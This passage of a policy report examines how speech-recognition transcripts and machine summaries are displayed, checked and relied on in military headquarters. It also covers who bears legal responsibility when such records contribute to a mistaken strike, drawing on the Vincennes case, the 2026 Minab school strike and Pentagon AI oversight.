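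In their user study, highlighting did not significantly change how many errors people removed, whether it underlined about 4% of the words or 13% to 21%. With the sparser version, people were more likely to edit the underlined words, so underlining seems to have redirected their attention without increasing it. It doesn't directly take up people's time, but of the 16 people who commented on it, ten found it irritating and seven said they ignored it after a while.

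### Calibration

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the software is right. Among words marked 90% certain, nine in ten should be right. In the tests by Kuhn and colleagues, IBM's recogniser had an average score of 87% and a word error rate of 15%, so the two roughly agreed. Google's had an average score of 94% and a word error rate of 24%. (The comparison is rough, because the error rate includes dropped words.)

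Noise can worsen the mismatch between a speech recogniser's confidence scores and its accuracy. A recogniser that is well calibrated in a quiet room may be poorly calibrated when a headquarters uses it on speech from a moving vehicle.

| Score shown | Words | Errors the score implies | Actual errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 800 | 40 | 160 |
| 70% | 150 | 45 | 75 |
| 40% | 50 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 115 | 275 |

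If the screen shades every word with a confidence score below 80%, an operator who checks all 200 shaded words finds 115 errors. Another 160 errors are in the unshaded text, where the scores implied only 40.

Developers can correct overconfidence by adjusting the confidence scores to match the recogniser's accuracy on recordings with known transcripts. An adjustment made on office recordings will probably be wrong in a vehicle, so a headquarters needs test recordings from its own radio net. Calibration alone isn't enough, because a recogniser that marked every word 90% certain and got nine in ten right would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help users decide which word to replay.

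### What a language model's confidence refers to

A speech recogniser's confidence score is meant to show whether it transcribed a word correctly. A language model that summarises the transcript does not receive the audio. If a patrol said "five" but the transcript has "nine", the model can be highly confident in "nine" and still be reporting the transcript accurately.

The model's confidence can also mean different things. Its word probabilities measure how likely it was to write each word after the preceding text. "Trucks" may get a low probability only because "vehicles" would have fitted equally well. A stated confidence is a number the model generates on request, in the same way as the rest of its text, and it often stays high when the answer is wrong.

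Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested both kinds on 192 people, who answered eight hard medical questions with help from a model that got half of them wrong. The group that saw each word shaded according to its probability agreed with the model 73% of the time, compared with 67% for people who saw no marking, but the group's answers were no more accurate. Perhaps the unshaded words looked as if someone had approved them.

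Another group saw a stated score for each step of the model's reasoning. They opened the source links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% without scores, and also searched the web less. They seem to have relied on the scores instead of checking. The word shading used probabilities and the steps used stated numbers, so the experiment can't separate the effect of marking words or steps from the effect of the kind of score. Neither design gives much reason to put more scores on a commander's screen.

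People also disagree about what "confidence" means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users. Some read a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer, so checking it again was unnecessary. In the researchers' experiment with 5,151 people, confidence and source labels had only small effects on trust. Participants barely distinguished correct answers from wrong ones, rating their accuracy 3.78 and 3.63 out of 5 respectively.

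A screen should describe the problem instead of giving only a percentage, because "Confidence 62%" could mean either that the audio was unclear or that the system found no source. An operator who sees "sound unclear" knows to replay the audio, and one who sees "no source found" knows to open the reports.

### Alternatives for digits and call signs

A speech recogniser usually scores several candidate words before it outputs one. For the few words where a substitution would matter, the display can also show the second most likely word. For example, an operator might see a grid reference as eight boxes, with "9 or 5?" in one of them. Replaying the audio and choosing might take seven or eight seconds. For call signs, the software can limit the choices to stations on the net. This design helps with substitutions such as "six" for "two", which look normal in a transcript.

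The evidence for this design is indirect. Adding aircraft positions improved call-sign recognition, which supports narrowing the list, but that study did not test people choosing from one. The list may also omit the right answer. An operator who has to choose between 9 and 5 may pick one of them even if the patrol said "one". A station that joined the net an hour ago may be missing from the list and be recorded as the listed station that sounds most like it. The screen needs a "neither" button that prompts the operator to call the sender.

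### Reading critical items back

Radio operators already read important items back to the sender, who confirms or corrects them. With transcription software, the receiver should read from the screen rather than from memory, because the map will use the digits on the screen. If the software transcribes "five" as "nine" and the operator reads back "five" from memory, the sender will confirm it and the map will still show "nine".

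Read-back is a stronger check than replay because the sender knows what the message should be. It works even when the recording is too poor for anyone to understand, and it can catch a dropped "not" if the receiver reads the whole order. With a 5% chance of error in each digit, about a third of eight-digit grid references contain a mistake. If senders noticed nine in ten of those mistakes during read-back, about one reference in 30 would still be wrong. The nine-in-ten rate is an assumption, and tired senders sometimes say "correct" to whatever they hear.

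Read-backs also take up airtime. At ten seconds each, 60 an hour occupy the radio net for ten minutes, and every transmission gives an enemy another chance to locate the radio. Units should probably reserve them for call signs, positions, quantities and orders that contain "not". Read-backs can't be used to check intercepts, because the listener can't ask the enemy to confirm what was said.

Software can shorten corrections by saying aloud what it has understood. *The Requirements and Applications of Speech Recognition Technology* (Reed, 2004) describes a US Army speech recogniser that did this for helicopter pilots. If a pilot said "hydraulic backup pump on" and the software missed "backup", it immediately answered "hydraulic", and the pilot repeated only the rest.

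### Speaking compared with typing

Reed also compared continuous speech with manual entry by keyboard and trackball. Eighteen people each entered the same scripted request for artillery fire three times by each method, on a portable computer in a laboratory. Manual entry took 92% longer than speech when nobody made a mistake, and 74% longer when Reed included the time spent correcting errors.

Speech produced more errors than manual entry, with 14 in 904 spoken words against 5 in 913 manual operations. If each error fell in a different message, about one in four spoken messages and one in eleven manual messages contained an error. An older kind of recogniser, which needed a pause between words, produced 68 errors and was slower than typing.

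Nobody in the test had to dictate a grid reference, which would have been the hardest item. People gave the enemy's location by moving a cursor to a point on the map and saying "here". They could also see the form and correct it at once, while a patrol on the radio can't see the headquarters' screen. Each person had trained the recogniser on their own voice, and Reed worked for the Army centre that had developed it. However, Reed argued that testing in a laboratory gives typing an advantage, because typing gets harder in a moving vehicle. Speaking the words and pointing to the place still looks sensible for a soldier who has a tablet.

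### Linking summaries to their sources

In a linked summary, the operator points at a phrase and the screen highlights the passage it came from. *Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024) tested this on machine summaries of medical notes. Twenty people answered questions about summaries containing fabrications that GPT-4 had actually produced. They answered 12.5% correctly without the links and 70% with them, and their average time fell from 2.9 minutes to 1.8. A fabricated phrase either had no link or led to a related passage, which often contradicted it.

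Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, tested a similar display for statistics about website visitors. Pointing at a statistic opened a panel showing the steps that produced it. In two experiments with 90 people each, the panels raised people's accuracy ratings for correct claims and lowered them for wrong ones, compared with no explanation. Many designs raise both ratings or lower both. Participants did not have to act on the claims, however.

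Ordinary links to whole documents help less. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people a model's answers to difficult questions. When the answers came without explanations, adding links cut agreement with wrong answers from 78% to 68%. But 189 people never clicked a link. Those who did spent 2.1 minutes on the question, compared with 1.1 minutes without clicking, and still got only 37% right when the model was wrong. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that people made little use of references in several chatbots. Use was highest in ChatGPT, where people still hovered over references only about 22% of the time and clicked on them about 12% of the time.

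A link that doesn't support its sentence can be worse than no link, because it can still make people trust the answer more. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions. Some answers came with links the researchers had taken at random from other people's questions. People trusted these answers less than answers with relevant links but more than answers with no links. They checked the links on fewer than 10% of the answers that had any.

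Links to sources can also be wrong by accident. Medical experts reviewed 159 of the links that Kambhamettu and colleagues generated and found 12 wrong and 18 slightly off in meaning. The German deepCOM tool always cited a source, even when the right answer was "none".

The screen should show a short source passage beside each summary sentence. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), eight people checked a model's answers against evidence. They found the evidence selected by the researchers' own tool more useful than passages from ordinary retrieval, which one participant said looked "more like a search result". Long evidence was hard to interpret even when all of it was needed. A separate program can compare each sentence with its passage and flag mismatches, though it will miss some.

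A full check is also slow, even with links. In a study by Kambhamettu and colleagues, medical experts took 10 to 25 minutes to validate both the text and the links of a typical 150-word summary of a 300-word note.

### Unused reports, probability terms and conflicts

An interface can reveal omissions by marking which source passages a summary covers. Links from summary sentences to the source can't do this, because an omitted fact has no sentence to link from. In the medical display, readers could hold down a key to highlight every source passage that the summary covered, which left the omitted passages unhighlighted. Two participants noticed passages they wanted to understand that the summary had not addressed, but the experiment did not measure how many omissions people found.

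For a batch of 40 reports, a more practical design is a list of the unused reports with the reason each was left out: the search did not select it, the program cut it for length, or the model received it but did not use it. If the summary used 12 reports, reading the other 28 headings at three seconds each would take about a minute and a half. The headings should come from the reports, because a machine-written heading could omit the bridge's weight limit again. A ranked list would be faster to read, and in Lin and colleagues' study, doctors confirmed more than half of the likely omissions that a program picked out.

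The easiest way to preserve a word like "possibly" is to have the software copy it from the source into its own field and display it in quotation marks. A simple text comparison can then warn the operator if the summary uses a different term. NATO already asks analysts to rate likelihood on five steps, from very likely to very unlikely, and to rate confidence separately as high, medium or low. Nitzl and colleagues report that the soldiers who tested deepCOM filled in both scales. A summary could include the same two fields and leave them empty if the source gave no rating. This adds almost no reading time, but it makes the prose stiffer.

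Conflicts between reports are useful to an operator, but a fluent summary tends to hide them. If a patrol counts two trucks and a drone operator counts five, the screen should show both numbers with their times and sources. The best evidence is a side result in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Three of the model's twelve wrong explanations happened to contradict themselves, and people agreed with those answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% for the consistent ones. The experiment did not assign the contradictions at random, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gap. Showing conflicts creates work, because someone has to decide whether two reports disagree or whether three more trucks arrived in between.

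### Labels and reminders

Readers of the false report about the Chinese ship would have known that AI had helped to write it if the report had carried a label of machine authorship that survived copying. A note in the file's properties disappears when someone pastes a paragraph into another document, so the label has to be part of the paragraph's text. The software should also keep the label in every reissue and add to it instead of replacing it, which will help investigators.

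An AI label adds a line to read, and people will stop noticing it if most paragraphs carry one. It also does little on its own. In the experiment with 2,784 people, the wrong suggestions carried an AI label, but people still corrected fewer of them when making corrections took more effort. A useful label shows what has been checked, for example "Machine summary of three radio reports. Grid confirmed by sender. Nothing else checked."

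General reminders are even weaker. GenAI.mil reminds users to double-check everything it provides (Lopez, 2025, *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool*). In the email announcing the tool, Hegseth told staff that AI "should be in your battle rhythm every single day". The reminder doesn't change with the stakes, whether the output is a lunch menu or a casualty count, and it doesn't make any source easier to reach. At the medical experts' pace, checking 20 short summaries a day would take three to eight hours.

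Knowing that AI makes mistakes prompts some checking. In Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment, many of the people who saw no uncertainty marks looked answers up for that reason. Even with links and a search box beside the text, they accepted about half of the wrong answers. A specific warning, such as "two grid references in this summary are unconfirmed", would at least show the operator where to start checking.

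### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Some designs deliberately slow operators down by making them read the key reports and record a judgment, such as the enemy's location and strength, before the summary opens. This gives them something to compare with the summary and is meant to reduce automation bias. *AI Watchdog* cites research in which such forced steps reduced that bias more reliably than explanations did. It also cites a test with 373 people in which three forced designs failed to reduce bias in judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients.

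The military evidence is inconclusive. The West Point cadets had to answer before they saw the advice, which may be one reason they seldom followed it when it was wrong. But Kahn and colleagues had no comparison group that saw the advice before answering.

A lighter version asks a question before the user can accept the output. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 214 people who used AI for writing tasks. Before reviewing a draft, one group had to identify the assumptions in the AI's plan, a second had to work out how the result would change if one step were different, and a third did both. The question about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding to mental load, and doing both did not help further. People thought the question about changing a step was more helpful, so a headquarters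 should not choose between such designs by asking users which they like.

Reading the sources first uses up much of the time the summary was meant to save. It makes sense for a decision to fire or to board a ship, but makes little sense for fuel returns. Answering a question such as "Which report says these trucks are the enemy's?" takes perhaps 20 seconds and could be enough of a check for decisions in between.

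### One radio report, from audio to briefing line

At 0615 a patrol with the call sign Three Two reports to its headquarters, Zero: "Zero, this is three two. Two trucks halted, grid four five one six, eight two zero seven. One possibly carrying fuel. No weapons seen." The recogniser turns "five" into "nine", which moves the trucks four kilometres east. It also writes "three two two trucks", so the sender could be station 32 or 322. The table follows the report through a screen that combines several of these designs. The times are guesses.

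| Stage | On the screen | What the operator does | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Sender "32 or 322?"; in the grid, "9 or 5?" | Picks 32, as the net has no station 322; replays the digit and still can't tell | 10 s |
| Read-back | The eight digits in large type | Reads them to the patrol, which corrects the second digit; picks 5 | 15 s |
| Spot report | Two trucks; 4516 8207; 0615; "possibly" fuel; no weapons seen | Compares the fields with the transcript and files the report | 10 s |
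| Draft summary, 1800 | "Enemy fuel trucks are at 4516 8207", with the patrol's words beside it and a warning that "possibly" is missing | Deletes "enemy"; restores the time, the doubt and "no weapons seen" | 20 s |
| Unused reports | "Engineers, 0910: bridge will not support tanks" | Adds the report to the summary | 15 s |

The evening briefing's line about the trucks then reads: "At 0615, patrol 32 saw two trucks halted at 4516 8207, one possibly carrying fuel. It saw no weapons. (Machine draft, corrected by the watch officer. Grid confirmed by sender.)"

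All this takes a little over a minute, most of it spent on the two problems the screen flagged. The watch officer at 1800 probably didn't take the 0615 call, so the note about the grid saves a second call to the patrol. The screen won't catch the error if the patrol misread its own map, because the patrol would confirm the wrong grid.

If the patrol had been out of radio contact, the operator could not have confirmed which digit was correct. The briefing line should then give the position as "4516 8207 or 4916 8207, unconfirmed". That is clumsy to read aloud, but a commander who hears it knows to find out which position is correct before firing at either.

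## Who answers for a decision based on a machine-written record

Suppose nobody notices the wrong digit in the patrol's 0615 report. The map then shows two trucks at 4916 8207, four kilometres east of where they are. The commander orders artillery fire on that position, and the shells kill a family in a farmhouse. A court cannot try the speech recogniser that made the mistake, so an investigator would look at the commander who gave the order, the operator who filed the transcript, the officer who approved the software and the company that supplied it. The state may also owe the survivors compensation, even if none of these people committed a crime.

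### The duty to verify a target

The central rule is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. People who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military, and must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't. The United States never ratified the protocol, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the laws of war, considers the duty part of customary law, which also binds states that have not joined the treaty.

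The duty in Article 57 applies to a staff officer who plans the artillery fire as well as to the commander. Switzerland at first accepted it only for officers commanding a battalion or larger unit, but dropped that reservation in 2005. An operator who only files a transcript neither plans nor decides on the attack, so Article 57 probably doesn't apply to them.

When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it defined "feasible" as what is practicable in the circumstances at the time, both humanitarian and military. In the farmhouse case, reading the grid reference back to the patrol would have taken about 15 seconds and would probably have exposed the wrong digit. A commander who knows this, has the time and skips the read-back can hardly claim to have done everything feasible. If the patrol is off the air and the trucks are carrying shells to guns that are firing on a town, going ahead without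 a read-back could meet that standard, although a drone might still be able to look at the spot first.

No treaty sets a maximum error rate for the tools a commander may rely on. The same speech recogniser may be accurate enough for deciding where to send a patrol but not for deciding where to fire shells.

The duty is harder to define when nobody has measured the error rate. Commanders have always relied on sources whose accuracy nobody had measured, including their own radio operators. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) cites research which found that few models used for tactical and operational planning, apart from those based on physics, had ever been adequately validated. By this reasoning, a transcript is another imperfect source.

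A commander usually knows how careful a particular radio operator is, but has no comparable knowledge of an untested speech recogniser. Probasco and colleagues suggest that commanders ask what a tool is meant to do and whether anyone tested it on that task, whether its data support its conclusions, and how its users understand the output. They warn that people will use a general-purpose model for tasks nobody has tested it on. A commander who doesn't know the error rate can't rule out that it is 30%, which seems like a reason to check more.

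### What the commander could have known

Courts judge commanders on what they knew at the time, not on what came out later. The best-known case is that of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who laid waste to northern Norway in 1944 because he expected a Soviet advance that never came. An American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him of that charge in 1948, because he could honestly have concluded from the facts as they appeared to him that the destruction was necessary. (It convicted him of other crimes.)

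Today a commander must be reasonable as well as honest. Britain's statement on the protocol refers to information "reasonably available" to the commander. In the case of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked in 2003 what a "reasonably well-informed person" making reasonable use of the available information would have expected.

Better software can raise this standard. When a headquarters had only a paper log, nobody could expect the commander to know more about a message than the log contained. If the transcript links directly to the recording, the patrol's actual words are reasonably available too. The commander's staff can't listen to a whole day's traffic, but they can usually play the three seconds that justify a strike.

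Responsibility depends partly on who knew the tool's error rate. If testers measured it and warned the units, a commander who ignored the warning has a weak defense. If the figure stayed in a procurement file, relying on the transcript may have been reasonable, and the people who withheld the figure from the units bear more responsibility. If no one measured the error rate, a court would look at other warnings, such as operators' complaints that the tool kept confusing "five" with "nine".

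### When a mistake becomes a crime

A commander can break Article 57 without committing a war crime. Most war crimes under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, require intent and knowledge, and someone who believed that the farmhouse was a pair of enemy trucks had no intent to kill civilians. For the gravest breaches, Additional Protocol I requires "wilful" conduct. Under the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the protocol, this includes recklessness, meaning the person accepts a known risk, but not ordinary carelessness.

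A commander's blame depends heavily on whether they knew the tool's error rate. A commander who is warned that a third of the grid references contain a wrong digit, and still fires on unconfirmed ones all week, starts to look reckless, while one who was never warned is at most careless. This gives armies a bad incentive to leave their tools' errors unmeasured, since doing so shields commanders from the more serious charge. The state could still be held responsible, because it is hard to argue that an army took every feasible precaution if it never tested the software that supplied its targets.

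Command responsibility, a separate doctrine that people often invoke too loosely, makes commanders liable for crimes by their subordinates that they failed to prevent or punish. Under Article 86 of the protocol, a commander must have known of the crime or had information that should have enabled them to conclude it was happening. Under the Rome Statute, the test is whether a military commander knew or "should have known". The doctrine doesn't fit the farmhouse case, because software isn't a subordinate and an accidental transcription error isn't a crime.

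Suppose a company reports that its soldiers have shot prisoners, but the machine summary of that night's forty reports leaves this out. The commander reads only the summary and does nothing, and the soldiers shoot more prisoners the next day. In its 2001 appeal judgment in the Čelebići prison camp case, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that the relevant information need only have been available to the superior, even if he had not read it. A commander could therefore be liable for failing to act on a report that the summary left out. If tests had shown that the summariser regularly drops important reports, the commander would find it very hard to plead ignorance. Without tests, that defence would be stronger but still not safe, because everybody knows that summaries leave things out.

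### The operator, the approving officer, the supplier and the state

An operator is more likely to face military discipline than a war crimes court. Under American military law, dereliction of duty includes negligence, and the Marine Corps has told users of GenAI.mil that they are accountable for what they produce with it. But in experiments, people who corrected live transcripts left about half the errors uncorrected. Punishing a corporal for missing what most people miss would be unfair and would not prevent the next error. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) describes in *Moral Crumple Zones* how blame for a complex system's failure tends to fall on the nearest human, who often had little control over it.

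The officer who approved the tool had more control, because they could have demanded tests on the unit's own radio traffic. But that officer may be hard to find. Article 36 of the protocol requires states to review the legality of new weapons and methods of warfare, but a program that summarises text may not count as either. If the tool was a general chatbot, somebody approved access to it, but perhaps nobody approved using it to work out what a particular ship was carrying.

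Suppliers have strong protection in American courts. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that a military supplier isn't liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier disclosed the dangers it knew of. A supplier that hid its software's known problem with negations would lose that defence. The protection is wider in combat, because American law bars suits over the military's combatant activities in wartime. After the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, victims' families sued the United States and companies that had built the ship's combat system. An appeals court dismissed their claims on this ground in *Koohi v. United States* (1992).

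Contracts may assign some responsibility, but the public rarely sees them. In March 2026, Senator Mark Warner and five colleagues asked six AI companies what rules governed the Pentagon's use of their models and what controls the companies had against misuse (Office of Senator Warner, 2026).

The state is, in principle, the easiest party to hold responsible. Under Article 91 of the protocol, it is responsible for everything its armed forces do and must pay compensation for violations where the case demands it, even if nobody has identified a guilty individual. Compensation is harder to obtain in practice. In 1996, eight years after the Iranians on the airliner died, the United States agreed to pay their families $61.8 million without accepting legal liability.

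### The dispute over a "responsibility gap"

Some philosophers think machines can cause harm that nobody can fairly be blamed for. Andreas Matthias (2004) named the problem in *The Responsibility Gap*. He argued that people are responsible for a machine only if they can control it and predict what it will do, and that they can't do this with machines that learn from experience. Robert Sparrow (2007) applied the argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots*. He argued that the programmers may have warned that the machine would sometimes choose wrongly, the commander can't foresee its choices, and punishing a machine is meaningless. Sparrow thinks a just war requires someone to be responsible for deaths, so he concludes that using such weapons is unethical. Human Rights Watch made a similar case on legal grounds in *Mind the Gap* (2015).

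Opponents answer that a person always decides to use the machine. The military lawyer Michael Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, argued that a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon remains accountable for that decision. Using an unpredictable tool where it could kill civilians is itself blameworthy. Daniel Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, adds that holding people responsible can include making them explain what happened or put it right, as well as blaming them.

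The ICRC's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Armed Conflict* (2019) holds that people cannot transfer their legal duties in war to a machine, and that software should support human decisions, not replace them. On this view, nobody in the farmhouse case could use the recogniser as an excuse. But the ICRC does not think existing law settles everything, and since 2021 it has called for new binding rules on autonomous weapons, including a ban on unpredictable ones. These rules would probably not cover a recogniser, because it does not select targets or fire weapons.

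The strongest version of the gap argument doesn't fit transcripts and summaries well, because a human read the text and gave the order, but a weaker version does. In the farmhouse case, the supplier tested on office speech, the approving officer was in a hurry, the operator had two other nets to listen to, and the commander trusted a map that had been accurate all week. Each of them did something slightly wrong, and perhaps none did enough to deserve punishment. Schmitt's answer is that the commander made the decision, but if that decision was reasonable given the information available, identifying the commander does nothing for the survivors.

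The disagreement is partly about what responsibility is for. Some people want to find an individual guilty, which will not always be possible. The state can still answer for the harm in those cases, and that is enough for people who mainly want compensation and a repaired system. In *War Torts*, Rebecca Crootof (2016) proposed a similar scheme, under which states would pay for serious harm caused by autonomous weapons even when nobody had committed a crime. The scheme could also cover software that supplies the facts behind a strike, though few states are likely to accept it voluntarily.

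### The Vincennes inquiry

The crew of the Vincennes gave their captain false information, although the ship recorded the true data. On July 3, 1988, the captain, Will Rogers, fired on Iran Air Flight 655 about seven minutes after it took off from Bandar Abbas. Crew members had told him that the aircraft was descending towards the ship and speeding up, and that its transponder was sending a code they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters.

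Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry compared these reports with data tapes from the ship's Aegis system. According to the tapes, the airliner had climbed steadily since take-off and was at about 12,000 feet, sending only a civilian code, when Rogers fired. Data from a nearby frigate matched the tapes. The tapes also helped explain the fighter code. An operator had probably left his equipment set to the area around the airport, where it could have picked up a military aircraft instead of the airliner.

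Fogarty concluded that stress may have played a major role, along with the crew's unconscious distortion of the data to fit the attack they expected. He found that Rogers had acted prudently on the information his crew gave him and did not recommend punishing him. Critics have faulted the inquiry, particularly for leaving details of the ship's position inside Iranian waters out of the public version. But even they could not have established from the crew's memories alone that the airliner was climbing.

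Speech recognition on the crew's internal voice circuits would not have helped, because people said "descending" and a perfect transcript would have included the word. An investigator with only that transcript, or a fluent summary of it, would have concluded that the aircraft was diving at the ship.

### What an investigator needs

The Vincennes investigators had sensor data and witnesses. Investigators of a decision based on a machine-generated record would need more evidence, because software may have changed the text several times between the radio and the commander's screen.

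| Material | What it would settle in the farmhouse case |
|---|---|
| Original audio | Whether the patrol said "five" or "nine" |
| First transcript, with any alternatives the recogniser scored | Whether the recogniser made the error, and whether it had registered doubt |
| Source reports, and the list the search step selected | Whether a report of civilians at the farmhouse existed and was left out |
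| Name, version and settings of each model | Whether the supplier knew of the fault or had recently changed the software |
| Instructions given to the model | Whether the wording of the question suggested the answer |
| Edits, with names and times | Whether a person or a program removed "possibly" |
| Approvals, and what was on the screen | Who accepted the line, and whether a warning was visible |

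Rerunning the same audio through the same model is a poor substitute for saving the original output. Whisper's fabrications often change from one run to the next, and a supplier may have replaced the model by the time investigators ask for it. Commercial models are also hard to examine from outside. In a 2026 audit, the Air Force told the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data and algorithms.

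A log of approvals that contains only a name and a time makes every operator look equally diligent. Recording whether the operator played the audio or opened the source is more informative, but operators who know this is recorded may click on sources without reading them.

### Keeping the recording

US federal agencies may not destroy records without authority from the National Archives. The Archives advises that an agency should keep AI use and results as a record if it relied on them to make decisions or conduct official business, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. The agency decides when use crosses from personal convenience into official business. An analyst who asks a chatbot about a ship's cargo "just to get a feel for it" could sincerely consider the exchange a personal convenience until the answer ends up in an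 intelligence report.

Ordinary retention rules can also let agencies keep the transcript and destroy the audio. A general schedule from the National Archives lets agencies destroy "intermediary" records once they have created the final record and no longer need the earlier ones, and its examples include recordings of meetings that have been fully transcribed. This makes sense when a careful person typed the transcript, but a unit that did the same with radio traffic would destroy the only evidence that its speech recogniser had made a mistake. Other military schedules may cover operational recordings, so the safest course is an explicit rule that units must keep the audio longer than the transcript.

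Storage space is a weak reason for deleting it. The 48-company division described earlier produces 2,304 minutes of speech a day. At 16 kilobits per second, a modest rate for clear speech, that is

2,304 × 60 × 16,000 ÷ 8 ≈ 276 million bytes

or about 100 gigabytes a year, which fits on a memory card. Security is a better objection, since an enemy who captured the card would learn a great deal. Encryption and regular transfers to a rear headquarters would reduce that risk, though not for a vehicle that loses its connection.

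In a dispute over what someone said, the recording normally takes precedence over the transcript. American federal courts generally require the original recording to prove its contents, and courts-martial have a matching rule. If the original no longer exists, a court can accept other evidence, including a transcript, unless the party offering it destroyed the original in bad faith. The patrol leader could also testify from memory. A headquarters would benefit from following the same order of precedence in its daily work, for example by checking a disputed grid reference against the recording instead of relying on the machine's text.

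In late October 2026, Representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on two House committees, asked the White House for a briefing on its policies for retaining AI inputs and outputs. Wilkinson reports that they argued the Presidential Records Act of 1978 covers President Trump's exchanges with chatbots. They cited press reports that he had asked Grok how Venezuelans would respond to the capture of their president. They wanted the briefing by November 11, but by early December there was no public sign that they had received it.

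### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, an American strike hit a girls' primary school in Minab and reportedly killed about 120 children. Some people initially speculated that AI was to blame. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials and others who said that human analysts had failed to notice that the site had changed from military use to a school, or to record the change in the targeting database. Reviewers using that database would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

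Later reports attributed a larger role to software, but still not that of inventing a target. Press reports cited by 25 senators in a July letter said that an analyst had noted in 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school, but had recorded this in a tool that was not connected to the targeting database (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). The senators also cited a claim that officials had ignored warnings about outdated intelligence for the sake of "expediency".

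Investigators named over-reliance on AI as one cause of the attack on an Iranian primary school, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese account of American press reports. Some staff at Central Command had expected the Maven targeting system to flag outdated or conflicting information. Palantir, which supplies Maven, said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence. If both accounts are right, each side thought the other was responsible for checking.

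Legally, the case depends on verification. American doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, in which staff check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone requested this step for Minab. Human Rights Watch's *Middle East conflict attacks on civilians and harms to children must end* (2026) argued that the United States appeared not to have taken all feasible precautions. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) states that a UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. "Reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires.

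Central Command's investigation reached senior Pentagon leaders in April. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that those leaders had not released its findings by November 26. Without the findings, outsiders cannot tell how much of the failure was due to Maven, the database or the people who used both.

### American oversight in 2026

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy put speed first. It called for an "AI first" fighting force and for models free of supplier restrictions that might limit lawful military uses, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit published on October 14, 2026. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that the strategy also created a board that can waive testing requirements not set by statute, and told the department to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of release. That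 leaves very little time to measure how often a model drops a "not" from a unit's reports. Kane and Chaudhry support removing many of the old barriers, but they point out that a presidential memorandum in June made assurance one of its four aims without naming an office to provide it or directing any money to it.

On September 21, after the press reports about Minab and the Chinese ship, Senators Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons published a letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. They asked for inspectors general, the departments' internal watchdogs, to have unrestricted access to investigate both incidents and look for other serious, undisclosed failures. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) quotes their view that tradecraft standards should ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated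 errors". Neither a summariser nor a human analyst can meet that standard. A requirement to measure and report errors would be easier to enforce.

GAO audited Responsible AI, the Pentagon's programme for safe and trustworthy AI. As of February 2026, the central office had filled three of its ten authorised posts (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and 29 of the programme's 64 planned tasks were incomplete in April 2026, according to the summary of the audit in Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026).

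GAO also asked ten military organisations about one use of AI each. Three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the output, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The Marine Corps said the Responsible AI tools weren't available on classified systems, where most intelligence summaries are. Ten cases can't represent the 378 uses of AI the department had counted by February, and GAO did not test any tool's accuracy.

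The office that oversees operational testing of major weapons has shrunk as well. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that in May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office's authorised civilian posts cut from 126 to 30, though staffing later partly recovered. The cut left fewer people who could measure error rates, although the office may never have been the right body to test a chatbot.

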